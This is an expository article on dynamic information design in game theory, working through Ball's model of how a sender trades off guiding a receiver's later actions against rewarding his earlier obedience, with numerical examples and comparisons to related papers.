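# Guiding Later Decisions and Rewarding Earlier Ones: The Trade-off in Dynamic Information Design with Forward-Looking Receivers

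## What a sender can do with information over time

Dynamic information design is a branch of game theory that studies how a sender (she), who controls information, releases it over time to a receiver (he), who acts on it. The sender cannot choose the receiver's actions, and in most of these models she cannot pay him either. She can influence him only through an information policy, which is a rule for what to disclose about the state after each history of events, including the receiver's own past actions if she can see them. The state is the unknown fact that matters for payoffs, such as whether a product is safe.

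Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, gives the example of a source who leaks protected material to a media outlet and uses the promise of further leaks to demand slanted coverage. Suppose she leaks to a newspaper editor. Each leak makes his stories more accurate, which she wants up to a point. The prospect of more leaks also gives her influence over him, because he will print a kinder story than he thinks right if an unkind one might end the supply. But once he has all the material, she has nothing left to promise, and he prints what he likes. If she withholds material to keep her influence, he gets things wrong that she would have liked him to get right.

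The guiding effect of a disclosure is the change in the receiver's later actions because he knows more, and the rewarding effect is the change in his earlier actions because he expects the disclosure. In each of the eight models below, the sender faces a trade-off between these two effects, and the solution is explicit enough to work through with numbers. The models cover fixed and changing states, repeated choices and one-time decisions to stop, and senders who can and cannot commit to future disclosures.

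### Commitment, and why beliefs average to the prior

A receiver who suspects the sender of slanting her reports will discount them. Most of the models avoid this problem by assuming commitment, which means that the sender announces how her signal will depend on the state and must then pass on the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard one-shot case. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of her investigation, but she designs it, choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

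Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because the defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If an investigation fully reveals the truth, he convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth. It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it reports "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the "guilty" report then covers all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Only 30 of these 60 are guilty, so by Bayes' rule a judge who reads "guilty" believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.5. He is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes he breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so he convicts 60 percent of defendants even though he knows that 70 percent are innocent.

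She cannot raise the probability of conviction above 0.6, because the judge's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to his prior, 0.3. If he expected evidence to raise his belief on average, he should already have raised it. Here his belief is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3. Since he convicts only at a belief of at least 0.5, a conviction probability q requires 0.5 × q to be at most 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. The same constraint on average beliefs applies in every model in this field. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. Their solution, the best one-off disclosure, is the static persuasion policy, and it is the natural benchmark for what a sender gains from having more than one period.

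Within-period commitment binds the sender only to today's signal. Long-run commitment also binds her to future signals, so a promise of later disclosure is credible even when she would rather not keep it. A reputation for honesty is an imperfect substitute for commitment. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, repeated play earns the sender her committed payoff only if her best committed strategy contains no lies, meaning that she always sends the same message when she observes the same thing. The prosecutor's strategy does not meet this condition, because innocent defendants sometimes get one report and sometimes the other.

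### What a disclosure is worth to the receiver

To use information as a reward, the sender needs to know what the receiver would give up for it. The value of information is the receiver's expected payoff with it minus his expected payoff without it. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody and gets 70 verdicts in 100 right. With the investigation that guides him best from the prosecutor's point of view, he convicts 60 defendants, half of them rightly, and acquits 40, all rightly, so he again gets 70 right. That investigation is therefore worth nothing to him, and he would give up nothing to get it. A fully revealing investigation would be worth 0.3 to him, but it would halve her convictions.

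Suppose a receiver guesses the outcome of a fair coin toss that has already happened, and gets a payoff of 1 if he is right. His expected payoff is 0.5 without information and 1 if he knows the outcome, so the information is worth 0.5 to him. The sender offers to tell him the outcome tomorrow, before he guesses, if he does her a favour today. He counts a payoff tomorrow as δ times a payoff today, where the discount factor δ is at most 1. The largest loss he will accept today in return, however she words the promise, is δ × 0.5, which is 0.45 when δ is 0.9.

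The conflict appears once the receiver has to guess the same coin today as well as tomorrow. Suppose the sender gives him a hint today that is right with probability q, and he learns his score only at the end. He can still use the hint tomorrow, so getting the full answer then raises his chance of guessing correctly by only 1 − q.

| Chance that today's guess is right (q) | Value of the full answer tomorrow | Most he gives up today, with δ = 0.9 |
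|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The more accurate the sender makes the receiver's guess today, the smaller the reward she can offer for tomorrow. The strength of this trade-off depends on how long the state lasts. If the state is like a coin tossed anew each day, today's hint is useless tomorrow, so the sender can share information freely without losing influence over the receiver. Many of the models fall between this case and one where the coin is tossed only once.

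### Obedience, and silence as the harshest punishment

The right-hand column of the table is an example of an obedience constraint. The receiver follows a recommendation only if today's payoff from following it, plus the discounted value of what the policy gives him afterwards, is at least his reservation value. His reservation value is what he can get by disobeying, receiving no further information, and acting on what he already knows.

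Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2020), in *Contracting over persistent information*, explain why permanent silence is the sender's strongest threat when the state never changes. Write m(p) for the receiver's best payoff in a period when he holds belief p and gets no help. He can always ignore every later signal and repeat that same best action, so no disclosure policy can push his average payoff below m(p). Permanent silence holds him to exactly m(p), so it is the worst the sender can do to him, and threatening it lets her ask for the most. The argument assumes that he has no other source of information and that she cannot fine or dismiss him. If the state changes, silence can hurt even a receiver who knows today's state perfectly, because his knowledge becomes outdated, and Ball's model relies on this.

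The threat also simplifies the sender's problem. She loses nothing by only recommending actions, since any further detail only helps the receiver to disobey profitably. She also loses nothing by permanently withholding information after the first refusal. Ball proves that, in his setting, a sender can induce every achievable pattern of behaviour this way.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives an example that shows how much a sender can gain from the threat. The paper is mainly about a sender who has to discover what the receiver believes, but it first solves the case where she knows. In the example, there are three actions and three states, and the state is drawn afresh each period with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The receiver gets 1 for the action that matches the state. The sender gets 1 from the first action, 1/2 from the second and nothing from the third, whatever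 the state. Without information from her, he picks the third action and expects 0.5. The static persuasion policy gives her an expected payoff of 0.7, while his stays at 0.5.

With two periods and a fully patient receiver, the sender does better. In the first period she recommends her favourite action regardless of the state, which gives her 1 and him 0.2. In the second she informs him well enough that he expects 0.8, while she gets 0.55. Her average is 0.775. If he obeys, he gets 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 in total. If he refuses, she gives him no information afterwards and he gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the obedience constraint holds with equality. The 0.3 he gives up in the first period equals the value of the information he gets in the second. Each state is a fresh draw, so nothing she says in the first period makes that information less valuable to him. She loses from providing it only because a better-informed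 receiver takes the third action, which earns her nothing, 30 percent of the time. Under static persuasion he would take the second action in those cases, which is worth 1/2 to her, so she gets 0.55 in the second period instead of 0.7.

The sender's gain from varying her policy over time depends on the receiver's patience. With twenty periods and a receiver whose discount factor is 0.7, Li and Lin compute an average payoff of about 0.728 for the sender, a modest gain over the 0.7 she gets from the static policy. Below a discount factor of about 0.5, she does best by repeating the static policy every period. They also prove that when the sender knows what the receiver believes, a more patient receiver never leaves her worse off.

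### Receivers who do not look ahead

The first papers on disclosure over time studied the extreme case of a myopic receiver, who picks whatever is best for him today given his current belief. Promises of future information therefore don't affect his choice. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) points out that a sender who faces a new short-lived receiver every period is in the same position, since no receiver stays long enough to benefit from a promise.

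Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, study an adviser who earns a fixed fee each time an investor invests. The state of the market changes at random but with some persistence, and the investor invests whenever his expected return is not negative. The adviser still faces a trade-off over time, though only between guiding now and guiding later, because revealing information to earn today's fee uses up some of the advantage she could have used later. The paper analyses the greedy policy, under which she discloses only as much as she needs to maximise today's payoff. If the investor is already willing to invest, she says nothing, since she can reveal tomorrow anything she might reveal today. If he is not, she splits his belief as the prosecutor does, making the belief that leads him to invest as likely as she can. Renault and colleagues prove that this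 policy is optimal whenever there are two states, and they construct a counterexample with three.

Horner and Skrzypacz's survey gives a smaller example in which greed fails. The state stays the same over two rounds, and the investor starts with a belief of 0.2 that it is good. He needs a belief of 0.8 to invest in the first round, and either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, in the second. The greedy adviser moves his belief to 0.8 with probability 1/4 and to 0 otherwise, and earns (1 + β)/4, where β is the weight on the second round. If she discloses nothing in either round, she earns β/2, because half the time his original belief is enough for him to invest in the second round. Silence already earns more than greed whenever β exceeds 1.

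The best-known model with a myopic receiver comes from *Beeps* (Ely 2017), in which a worker stops to check his email once he thinks it likely enough that a message is waiting, and the sender wants him to keep working. Suppose messages arrive at an average rate of one an hour and he checks when the probability he assigns to a message waiting passes 0.5. With no alert, he checks after about 42 minutes. With a beep at each arrival, he works until the first message, which takes 60 minutes on average. Ely (2016) derives the optimal policy in the article's online appendix. It is a delayed beep, which in this example sounds 42 minutes after the message arrives. Until he hears it, the worker can infer only that the inbox was empty 42 minutes ago, so his belief rises to 0.5 and stays there, and he works for 102 minutes on average.

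Ball reports that in an earlier version of Ely's paper, the solution was the same for a worker who looks ahead, and he attributes this to there being only two actions. The prosecutor example shows why. Suppose she faces the same judge in a long run of cases, both are equally patient, and she can promise him anything about later investigations. The judge can get 70 verdicts in 100 right by acquitting everyone, so he must average at least 70 under her policy. His score is 70, plus the number of guilty defendants he convicts, minus the number of innocent defendants he convicts. He therefore can't convict more innocent defendants than guilty ones, and since only 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, he can convict at most 60 in total. The static policy already gets her 60. With Li and Lin's third action, one-off persuasion achieves less than the receiver would tolerate on average, and promises can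 make up part of the difference.

### Conditional and merely anticipated disclosure

A forward-looking receiver can respond to future information through two channels, and they need different things from the sender.

The sender can make disclosure conditional, informing the receiver only if he has done as she asked. The favour traded for the coin's outcome and Li and Lin's first period both work this way. To do this, the sender has to observe the receiver's actions. Ball notes that in his model a sender who could not see them would lose all her leverage. The receiver would act on his best estimate of the state every time, and she would do best to tell him everything at once.

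Disclosure that will arrive whatever the receiver does can also change his earlier actions, because he anticipates it. This happens when today's action affects how much use he can make of tomorrow's news. If the receiver in the coin example can place only one bet and cannot take it back, betting now is worth 0.5. If he knows that the outcome will be public tomorrow, waiting is worth δ, so he waits whenever δ is above 0.5. The sender does not monitor him or threaten to withhold information. If he could guess again each day, the same announcement would not change today's guess.

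Models of waiting and listening rely on this channel. In the game that Horner and Skrzypacz describe between a regulator and a medical device maker, the regulator delays a recall because he expects the firm to disclose another test result, even though the firm has made no binding promise to do so. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), listening takes effort, and a sender who can credibly promise to reveal more later gives the receiver a reason to continue. Anticipation can also affect how much information people gather themselves. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports that the promise of free information in the future leads people to buy more information now rather than wait.

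Anticipated disclosure can also hurt the sender. Some senders want the receiver to act early, for instance by launching a product, but a receiver who expects news has a reason to wait. In the version of the game that Horner and Skrzypacz report, such a sender reveals everything immediately and can end up worse off than if she had no information.

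## The trade-off in a two-period example

Most of Ball's paper concerns a relationship with no end date, but he first works through a two-period version that takes only a little algebra. In each period the receiver chooses a number, his action a, and wants it as close as possible to another number, the state θ. The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount β. In the newspaper example, θ is how favourable an accurate story would be, a is how favourable the printed story is, and β is how much more favourable the source wants the printed story to be than an accurate one.

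In each period, the receiver's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the sender's is −(a − θ − β)², so the receiver wants the action to be θ and the sender wants it to be θ + β. They disagree about the level of the action, but both want it to move with the state, so the sender has a reason to inform the receiver even when she gets nothing in return.

The first state, θ₁, is normal with mean 0 and variance σ₁², and the second is θ₂ = ρθ₁ + ε, where ε is an independent normal shock with mean 0 and variance σ². The parameter ρ measures persistence, and the states are independent when ρ = 0. Both players discount second-period payoffs by a factor δ ≤ 1. The sender sees the states and the receiver's first action, and she commits at the start to an information policy for both periods. The receiver learns only from her signals. He doesn't see his first-period payoff, because he could infer from it how far his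 action was from θ₁.

### Solving backwards

In the second period the receiver has no later payoffs to consider, so he chooses his best estimate of θ₂. The sender can affect how accurate he is, but she can't shift his average action by any of her bias β. Since both of them want him to be accurate, she tells him θ₂ exactly if he obeyed in the first period, which gives him a payoff of 0 and her −β². If he disobeyed, she tells him nothing, which is the harshest punishment available to her.

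Two numbers describe the first period. The posterior variance v₁ is the uncertainty about θ₁ that remains after the sender's signal, and the action bias b₁ is the amount by which she asks the receiver to exceed his own best estimate. If he obeys, his action misses θ₁ by b₁ plus his estimation error. The error averages to zero, so his expected squared miss is v₁ + b₁². If he disobeys, he does best to choose his estimate itself, and he loses only v₁ today. But tomorrow he has to guess θ₂ without help. He still has v₁ of uncertainty about θ₁, of which ρ²v₁ carries over, and the shock adds σ². Obeying is worthwhile if

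v₁ + b₁² ≤ v₁ + δ(ρ²v₁ + σ²).

The v₁ that he loses today either way cancels, which leaves the obedience constraint:

b₁² ≤ δ(ρ²v₁ + σ²).

The left side is the receiver's loss from the bias, and the right side is the value to him today of tomorrow's report. The term δσ² comes from a shock that hasn't happened yet, so the sender's first-period disclosure can't reduce it. The other term, δρ²v₁, is positive only because she left him uncertain about θ₁. If she tells him more today, v₁ falls, and so does the largest bias she can ask for.

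The sender chooses b₁ and v₁ to maximise

−(β − b₁)² − v₁ − δβ².

The last term is her second-period loss, which she can't change. The other two are the bias she fails to get and the imprecision of the first action. When the constraint holds with equality, rearranging it gives v₁ = b₁²/(δρ²) − σ²/ρ². Ball reads 1/(δρ²) as a price: each extra unit of squared bias costs the sender that much extra variance. A slightly larger b₁ brings her a marginal benefit of 2(β − b₁) and, through the extra variance, a marginal cost of 2b₁/(δρ²). Setting the two equal gives the interior optimum:

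b₁ = βδρ²/(1 + δρ²) and v₁ = b₁²/(δρ²) − σ²/ρ².

She therefore gets a fixed fraction of the bias she wants. The fraction is one half when δ and ρ both equal 1, and smaller when the receiver is less patient or the state is less persistent.

### The numbers

Let δ = ρ = σ = 1 and β = 4, and let the receiver's prior variance of θ₁ be 5. The formulas give b₁ = 2 and v₁ = 3, so the sender reduces the variance from 5 to 3 in the first period. One way to do this is to report θ₁ plus random noise with variance 7.5. The receiver's best estimate of θ₁ is then 0.4 times the report. If the report is 2.5, he estimates θ₁ at 1, and the sender asks him to choose 3.

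The next table compares this with other amounts of early disclosure. In every row, the receiver learns θ₂ only if he obeys, and the sender asks for the most bias the receiver will accept.

| Variance left after period 1 (v₁) | Bias (b₁) | Sender's loss from missing bias | Sender's loss from imprecision | Sender's total payoff | Receiver's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full early disclosure) | 1 | 9 | 0 | −25 | −1 |
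| 1 | 1.41 | 6.69 | 1 | −23.69 | −3 |
| 3 (optimum) | 2 | 4 | 3 | −23 | −7 |
| 5 (no early disclosure) | 2.45 | 2.40 | 5 | −23.40 | −11 |

The sender's total includes the 16 that she loses in the second period whatever she does.

The first units of secrecy help her most. Moving from full disclosure to a variance of 1 loses her 1 in precision but reduces her loss from missing bias by 2.31. Moving from 3 to 5 loses her 2 in precision and reduces the other loss by only 1.60. Returns diminish because squared bias rises at a constant rate with secrecy, so the bias itself grows only as a square root, and because each further unit of bias matters less to her as the bias approaches 4. Diminishing returns also mean that she gains nothing by randomising how much she reveals. Tossing a coin between leaving a variance of 1 and leaving 5 would give her about −23.55 on average, which is worse than leaving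 3 for certain.

The receiver gets −7 whether he obeys or not. If he obeys, he loses 3 from imprecision and 4 from the bias in the first period, and nothing in the second. If he disobeys, he loses 3 in the first period and 3 + 1 = 4 in the second. The second-period report saves him 4, which equals his loss from the first-period bias, so his only net gain comes from the early signal. Without any information in either period, he would get −11. The early signal reduces his first-period loss by 2 and, because the state persists, would reduce his second-period loss by another 2 if he acted without the second-period report.

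The sender gets −43 if she stays silent in both periods and −32 if she discloses both states unconditionally, because the receiver is then perfectly accurate but never biased. Repeating the static persuasion policy also gives −32, since that policy is full disclosure in this model. The guiding effect therefore adds 11 to her payoff. If she still reveals θ₁ in full but makes the second report conditional on obedience, she gets −25, so the rewarding effect adds 7 without any loss of accuracy. The two effects conflict only in the last step, from −25 to −23, where she loses 3 from lower precision but reduces the loss from missing bias by 5.

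### Where the formula stops applying

The interior formula sometimes gives a negative variance, which is impossible. For example, if δ, ρ and σ stay at 1 and β falls to 1.5, the formula gives b₁ = 0.75 and v₁ = −0.44. The sender should instead reveal θ₁ completely and ask for a bias of √δ·σ = 1, which the receiver accepts because of the coming shock alone. Her payoff is then −0.25 − 2.25 = −2.5, compared with about −2.81 if she asked for only the formula's 0.75. She could get more bias by withholding some information, but she is already close to the bias she wants. Leaving a variance of 1 would lower her payoff by 1 through lost precision and raise it by only about 0.24 through the extra bias.

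The interior formula gives a nonnegative variance only if β is at least σ(1 + δρ²)/(√δ·ρ²). It also applies only if v₁ is no larger than the receiver's prior variance, since the sender can't increase his uncertainty. The complete solution for a persistent state therefore has four ranges.

| Sender's preferred bias β | With δ = ρ = σ = 1 and starting variance 5 | Optimal b₁ | Optimal v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
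| At most √δ·σ | Up to 1 | β | 0 |
| Above that, up to σ(1 + δρ²)/(√δ·ρ²) | 1 to 2 | √δ·σ | 0 |
| Above that, while the formula gives v₁ ≤ σ₁² | 2 to 4.90 | βδρ²/(1 + δρ²) | b₁²/(δρ²) − σ²/ρ² |
| Higher still | Above 4.90 | √(δ(ρ²σ₁² + σ²)) | σ₁² |

The published article leaves out the second range. Ball distinguishes three cases: β at most √δ·σ, a state with ρ = 0, and everything else. He gives the interior formula for the last case, and a footnote assumes that the starting variance is at least v₁ but not that v₁ is at least zero. His March 2023 preprint has the same cases and footnote. His claim that the obedience constraint holds with equality throughout the last case is still correct, because a sender who reveals everything and gets less than β will ask for as much bias as she can. Only the first-order condition fails. The omission doesn't recur in his infinite-horizon problem, where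 he explicitly requires the variance to be non-negative.

The missing range matters most when persistence is low. With β = 4, δ = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a bias of 0.04 and a variance of about −100. The correct values are a bias of 1 and a variance of 0, the same as when ρ = 0. With these values of β, δ and σ, the sender reveals everything in the first period whenever ρ² is 1/3 or less.

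### Persistence and the other parameters

If ρ is 0, v₁ disappears from the obedience constraint, so the sender reveals θ₁ and asks for the smaller of β and √δ·σ. Li and Lin's two-period example also has independent states, but there the sender's first recommendation contains no information, a pattern they call "first-exploit-then-compensate". This is because their sender likes the same action best in every state, so an informed receiver is of no use to her in the first period. Ball's sender instead wants the action to follow the state, so she provides all early information when doing so does not reduce her influence.

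Persistence seems to help the sender, even though it creates the trade-off. With β = 4 and the other numbers as before, she gets −23 when ρ is 1 and −25 when ρ is 0. This is because, with σ fixed, a higher ρ makes the second state harder to predict. She can always ignore the extra uncertainty, reveal θ₁ and get −25, but she can also use some of that uncertainty as a reward.

A fairer comparison holds the receiver's initial uncertainty about θ₂ fixed. With ρ = 1, the variance of θ₂ is 5 + 1 = 6. If ρ were 0 and the shock had a variance of 6, the sender could reveal θ₁ in full and still get a bias of √6, or about 2.45. Her payoff would be about −18.4. For a given initial variance of θ₂, she would therefore much prefer that it come from the future shock than from θ₁.

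Ball notes that the other parameters have effects in the same directions in the interior range as in the opening phase of his infinite-horizon solution.

With a higher β, the sender withholds more information and gets more bias. Raising β from 3 to 4 increases the bias b₁ from 1.5 to 2 and the variance v₁ from 1.25 to 3. Variance rises faster than bias because the receiver's cost depends on the square of the bias.

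A higher σ leaves the bias unchanged as long as the sender withholds some information. Larger future shocks make the second report more valuable, but they don't change what she must give up for an additional unit of squared bias. She uses the added value to inform the receiver better today. For example, if σ² rises from 1 to 2, b₁ stays at 2, v₁ falls from 3 to 2, and she gains 1. When she reveals everything and gets less than β, a higher σ increases the bias, while β and ρ have no effect on it.

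When δ or ρ² is higher, each unit of bias requires less variance, so she chooses more bias and b₁ rises. These two changes push v₁ in opposite directions, so it can rise or fall. With ρ² = 1, raising δ from 0.5 to 1 raises b₁ from 1.33 to 2 and v₁ from 2.56 to 3. With δ = 1, raising ρ² from 1 to 4 raises b₁ to 3.2 but lowers v₁ to 2.31. As long as δρ² is below 1, a rise in either parameter raises v₁. So v₁ can fall only if ρ is above 1 or below −1, meaning that the effect of today's state grows over time instead of fading.

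### Why the sender has to see the action

If the sender can't observe the first action, she can't make the second report depend on it, so the receiver sets b₁ to 0 and her best policy is to reveal both states. In the numerical example, her payoff falls by 9, from −23 to −32, and the receiver's rises by 7, from −7 to 0.

This argument doesn't depend on squared losses. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, studies a sender who advises a receiver indefinitely without seeing his actions, like a doctor who can't tell whether a patient takes the medicine. The receiver's current action can't affect anything later, so he loses nothing by choosing what is best for him today. Jain shows that the sender can't average more than her static persuasion payoff, even if she can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. In Ball's example that payoff is −16 per period, which gives the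 total of −32 over two periods.

Observation also helps senders who can't commit. In *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012) study repeated advice and prove that any pair of equilibrium payoffs possible when the sender can't see the receiver's actions is also possible when she can, but the reverse is false. In their counterexample, a patient sender and receiver can each average a payoff of 2 if she sees his actions. If she doesn't, this is no longer an equilibrium, because he can secretly replace one of his actions with another and raise his own average to about 2.5. When the states are independent, their results for patient players still hold if she sees only a noisy signal of his action, provided that he sees the signal too.

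In the two-period example, the sender must be able to carry out her threat as well as see the receiver's action. Once he has disobeyed, silence hurts her as much as him, since she also wants his second action to be accurate. With the numbers above, punishing him would lower her second-period payoff from −16 to −20. Without commitment, she would therefore reveal θ₂ even after he disobeyed. He would expect this and refuse any bias, and her payoff would return to −32. Her promise to reveal θ₂ if he obeys is easier to keep, because she wants to tell him everything at that point anyway.

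That depends on both players wanting the same disclosure at the end. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) examines a doctor who wants a fearful patient to take a medical test. Because the patient dislikes some information, offering more isn't always a reward, and the doctor may have to promise to disclose the result in a comforting way instead. Once the patient has taken the test, the doctor may prefer to disclose the result differently. A patient who foresees this won't take the test unless the doctor can commit to the promised disclosure in advance.

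## Advising on a changing state: reports whose delay shrinks to zero

In the two-period example, the sender has one occasion to withhold information and one to disclose it. A source who deals with an editor for years does both at once, because each leak rewards the editor for coverage he has already printed and leaves her with less to promise him for the next story. The main model in Ball's paper puts the same two players in a relationship with no end date, where time is continuous and the state keeps changing.

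The state θ follows the equation

dθ = κθ dt + σ dZ,

where Z is a Brownian motion, a path built up from tiny independent normal shocks. Over a short time dt, the shocks add σ² dt to the variance of the state. The term κθ dt pulls the state back towards zero if κ is negative and pushes it further away if κ is positive. With κ = 0, the state is a pure random walk. Its starting value θ₀ is normal with variance σ₀².

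The receiver chooses an action at every moment. The payoffs, what each player can see and the sender's commitment are the same as in the two-period example. Both players discount the future at rate r, and Ball weights payoffs so that losing 4 at every moment forever counts as a total loss of 4. He assumes that 2κ is less than r, since otherwise an uninformed receiver would expect an infinite loss.

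### From information policies to two curves

An information policy can respond to everything that has happened so far, so there are far too many policies to search directly. Ball first replaces the policies with the behaviour they lead to. As in the two-period example, the sender loses nothing by only recommending actions and permanently ending communication if the receiver disobeys. She then only has to check that the receiver would obey at every date.

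Suppose his variance is v when he refuses. He hears nothing more, and after a further time h his variance is

η(v, h) = e^(2κh) v + (e^(2κh) − 1) σ²/(2κ).

The first term is what remains of his present uncertainty, and the second comes from later shocks. When κ = 0, the formula becomes v + σ²h. His discount-weighted average loss over the future is (σ² + rv)/(r − 2κ). He obeys if his average loss from following the recommendations from now on, weighted the same way, is no greater than this.

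Continuous time creates a technical problem. If the sender reacts instantly to the receiver's actions, some badly behaved strategies let the receiver learn information from her reactions that she never sent. Ball sets out two conditions that a definition of a strategy must meet, and shows that the obedience test is correct under any definition that does.

The next simplification comes from the quadratic payoffs. Whatever the receiver's current estimate of the state, his expected loss is v + b² and the sender's is v + (β − b)², where b is again his action bias. Ball proves that the sender has no reason to let b and v vary with the news or with a coin toss. If she replaces a random bias and variance with their averages, neither player is worse off, because losses are linear in variance and convex in bias. The receiver's reservation value is also linear in variance, so he still obeys. The sender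 now only has to choose two curves, b(t) and v(t). This step relies heavily on the assumed payoffs, and Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, describes Ball's result as a full solution only for a linear-quadratic game with a Brownian state.

A variance curve is possible only if it starts at or below σ₀² and never rises faster than it would if the sender said nothing, a rate given by η. Ball calls a curve that meets both conditions Bayes-plausible.

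### Reporting old states

Ball's first theorem is that the sender can produce every Bayes-plausible curve with delayed reports. At time t she tells the receiver exactly what the state was at an earlier date φ(t), where φ never decreases. Only the most recent known value helps to predict the state, so he can ignore her earlier reports. If the delay is d, the variance of his belief is η(0, d), and the sender chooses the delay that gives the variance she wants. For instance, with κ = −0.5 and σ = 2, a delay of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.38.

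At the beginning there is no past to report, and even the exact value of θ₀ might tell the receiver too much. Ball therefore adds an invented past, in which the "state" at date −5 is θ₀ plus random noise with variance 5. The noise shrinks as φ(t) rises towards zero. Once φ(t) reaches zero, the sender reports θ₀ itself and then real later states, and she no longer needs to randomise.

The delayed beep in Ely's email model is a report of the same kind, as Ball points out, but its delay stays constant. In Ball's model, the sender shortens the delay over time and eventually removes it, because she rewards the receiver by reducing the receiver's uncertainty.

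### The price of bias

While the receiver is still uncertain, the sender's best policy gives him exactly his reservation value at every moment. If he strictly preferred to obey, she could inform him a little better for a short time. That would help her directly, and it would also make him more willing to obey at earlier dates. When the obedience constraint holds with equality throughout, differentiating it gives

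(r − 2κ) b² = 2κv + σ² − v′,

where v′ is the rate at which his variance changes. Without any new report, his variance would change at the rate 2κv + σ². The right side is therefore the reduction in variance that the sender's reports bring about per unit of time, and the left side is what a bias of b costs her in that currency.

The factor r − 2κ comes from the value of information to the receiver. If the sender removes one unit of variance now, she lowers the variance he faces after a time s by e^(2κs), and he discounts losses at that date by a factor of e^(−rs). Over all future dates, the reduction is worth 1/(r − 2κ) to him. A bias of b adds b² per unit of time to his losses, so she has to remove variance at the rate (r − 2κ)b² to compensate him. The factor is larger if he is impatient, or if the state soon returns to its usual level and makes old information useless. It corresponds to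 1/(δρ²) in the two-period case.

### The optimal policy

Ball's second theorem gives the two curves. If β is at most σ/√(r − 2κ), the sender gets everything she wants. She keeps the receiver perfectly informed, and he always adds β. He accepts this because losing all further information would hurt him at least as much as adding β does.

If β is larger, there are two phases. In the transition phase, both the bias and the variance fall. At a finite time T the variance reaches zero, and the stationary phase begins, in which the receiver always knows the current state and always exceeds it by σ/√(r − 2κ). If he is uncertain enough at the start, the bias is

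b(t) = βe^(−(r − 2κ)t) until it reaches σ/√(r − 2κ), and constant afterwards,

so T = ln(β√(r − 2κ)/σ)/(r − 2κ). The variance up to T is

v(t) = −σ²/(2κ) + [σ²(r − 2κ)/(2(r − κ))] × [e^(−2κ(T − t))/κ + e^(2(r − 2κ)(T − t))/(r − 2κ)].

The exponential decline of the bias has a short derivation. A loss that the receiver expects at time t makes him less willing to obey at every earlier moment. Let Λ(t) be the total amount by which one unit of the receiver's loss at t reduces the sender's payoff through those earlier constraints. The sender then chooses b to minimise (β − b)² + Λb², which gives b = β/(1 + Λ).

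We can find Λ by comparing what she loses and gains from leaving him with one more unit of variance at t. She loses 1 directly and Λ through the earlier constraints. She gains Λ′/(r − 2κ), because the extra variance makes refusal less attractive at t, where the constraint has weight Λ′. At the optimum the loss equals the gain, so Λ′ = (r − 2κ)(1 + Λ). There are no earlier constraints at t = 0, so Λ starts at zero and 1 + Λ = e^((r − 2κ)t).

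This also explains why she gets her full β at the start, but only a fraction of it with two periods. One more instant of bias requires extra uncertainty, but that uncertainty now lasts only an instant, so the loss of precision is negligible. The later she makes a demand, the longer the stretch of earlier promises it weakens.

### An example

Ball draws his figures for β = 3, r = 3, κ = −0.5 and σ = 2. Then r − 2κ is 4, and the permanent bias is 2/√4 = 1. The bias starts at 3 and reaches 1 after ln(3)/4, or about 0.27 units of time. This phase is short, but it carries 56 percent of the weight in both players' payoffs because they discount the future so heavily.

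The table assumes a starting variance of 4, the level at which this state's variance settles if nobody reports on it. The last column gives the delayed reports that produce the variance curve.

| Time | Bias | Variance | What the sender reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.13 | θ₀ plus noise with variance 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.46 | 1.72 | θ₀ plus noise with variance 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.01 | 0.87 | θ₀ plus noise with variance 0.6 |
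| 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.37 | The state 0.097 ago |
| 0.20 | 1.35 | 0.11 | The state 0.029 ago |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.01 | The state 0.003 ago |
| 0.27 onwards | 1.00 | 0 | The current state |

At time 0, a bias of 3 uses up 4 × 9 = 36 units of variance per unit of time. The movement of the state adds only 4 − 3.13 = 0.87, so the receiver's stock of uncertainty has to fall at a rate of about 35, which the sender can't sustain for long. In the stationary phase, the bias uses up 4 × 1 = 4, exactly what the new shocks add, so the stock stays at zero.

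The next table compares average payoffs under four policies.

| Policy | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Silence throughout | −13 | −4 |
| Full disclosure, whatever he does | −9 | 0 |
| Full disclosure from the start, as long as he obeys | −4 | −1 |
| Optimal policy | −3.13 | −3.34 |

As with two periods, most of the sender's gain involves no conflict between guiding and rewarding. Full disclosure improves her payoff by 4 through accuracy, and making it conditional on obedience adds another 5. Delaying the reports adds only 0.87 and lowers the receiver's payoff by 2.34. Delay therefore reduces their combined payoff, whereas payments would only transfer value between them.

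A planner who cared about both players might still withhold some information. Ball shows that maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with weight π on the sender, is equivalent to maximising the payoff of a sender whose preferred bias is πβ. With equal weights, πβ is 1.5, and the planner would start from a variance of about 0.23. With a weight of one third or less on the sender, the planner would disclose everything immediately.

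If the receiver knows more at the start, the sender has less information to offer. With a starting variance of 2 instead of 4, she makes no opening disclosure and follows the same curves from the point where the variance is 2. The bias starts at about 2.58 and never reaches 3, full disclosure comes after 0.24 units of time, and her average loss rises from 3.13 to 3.19.

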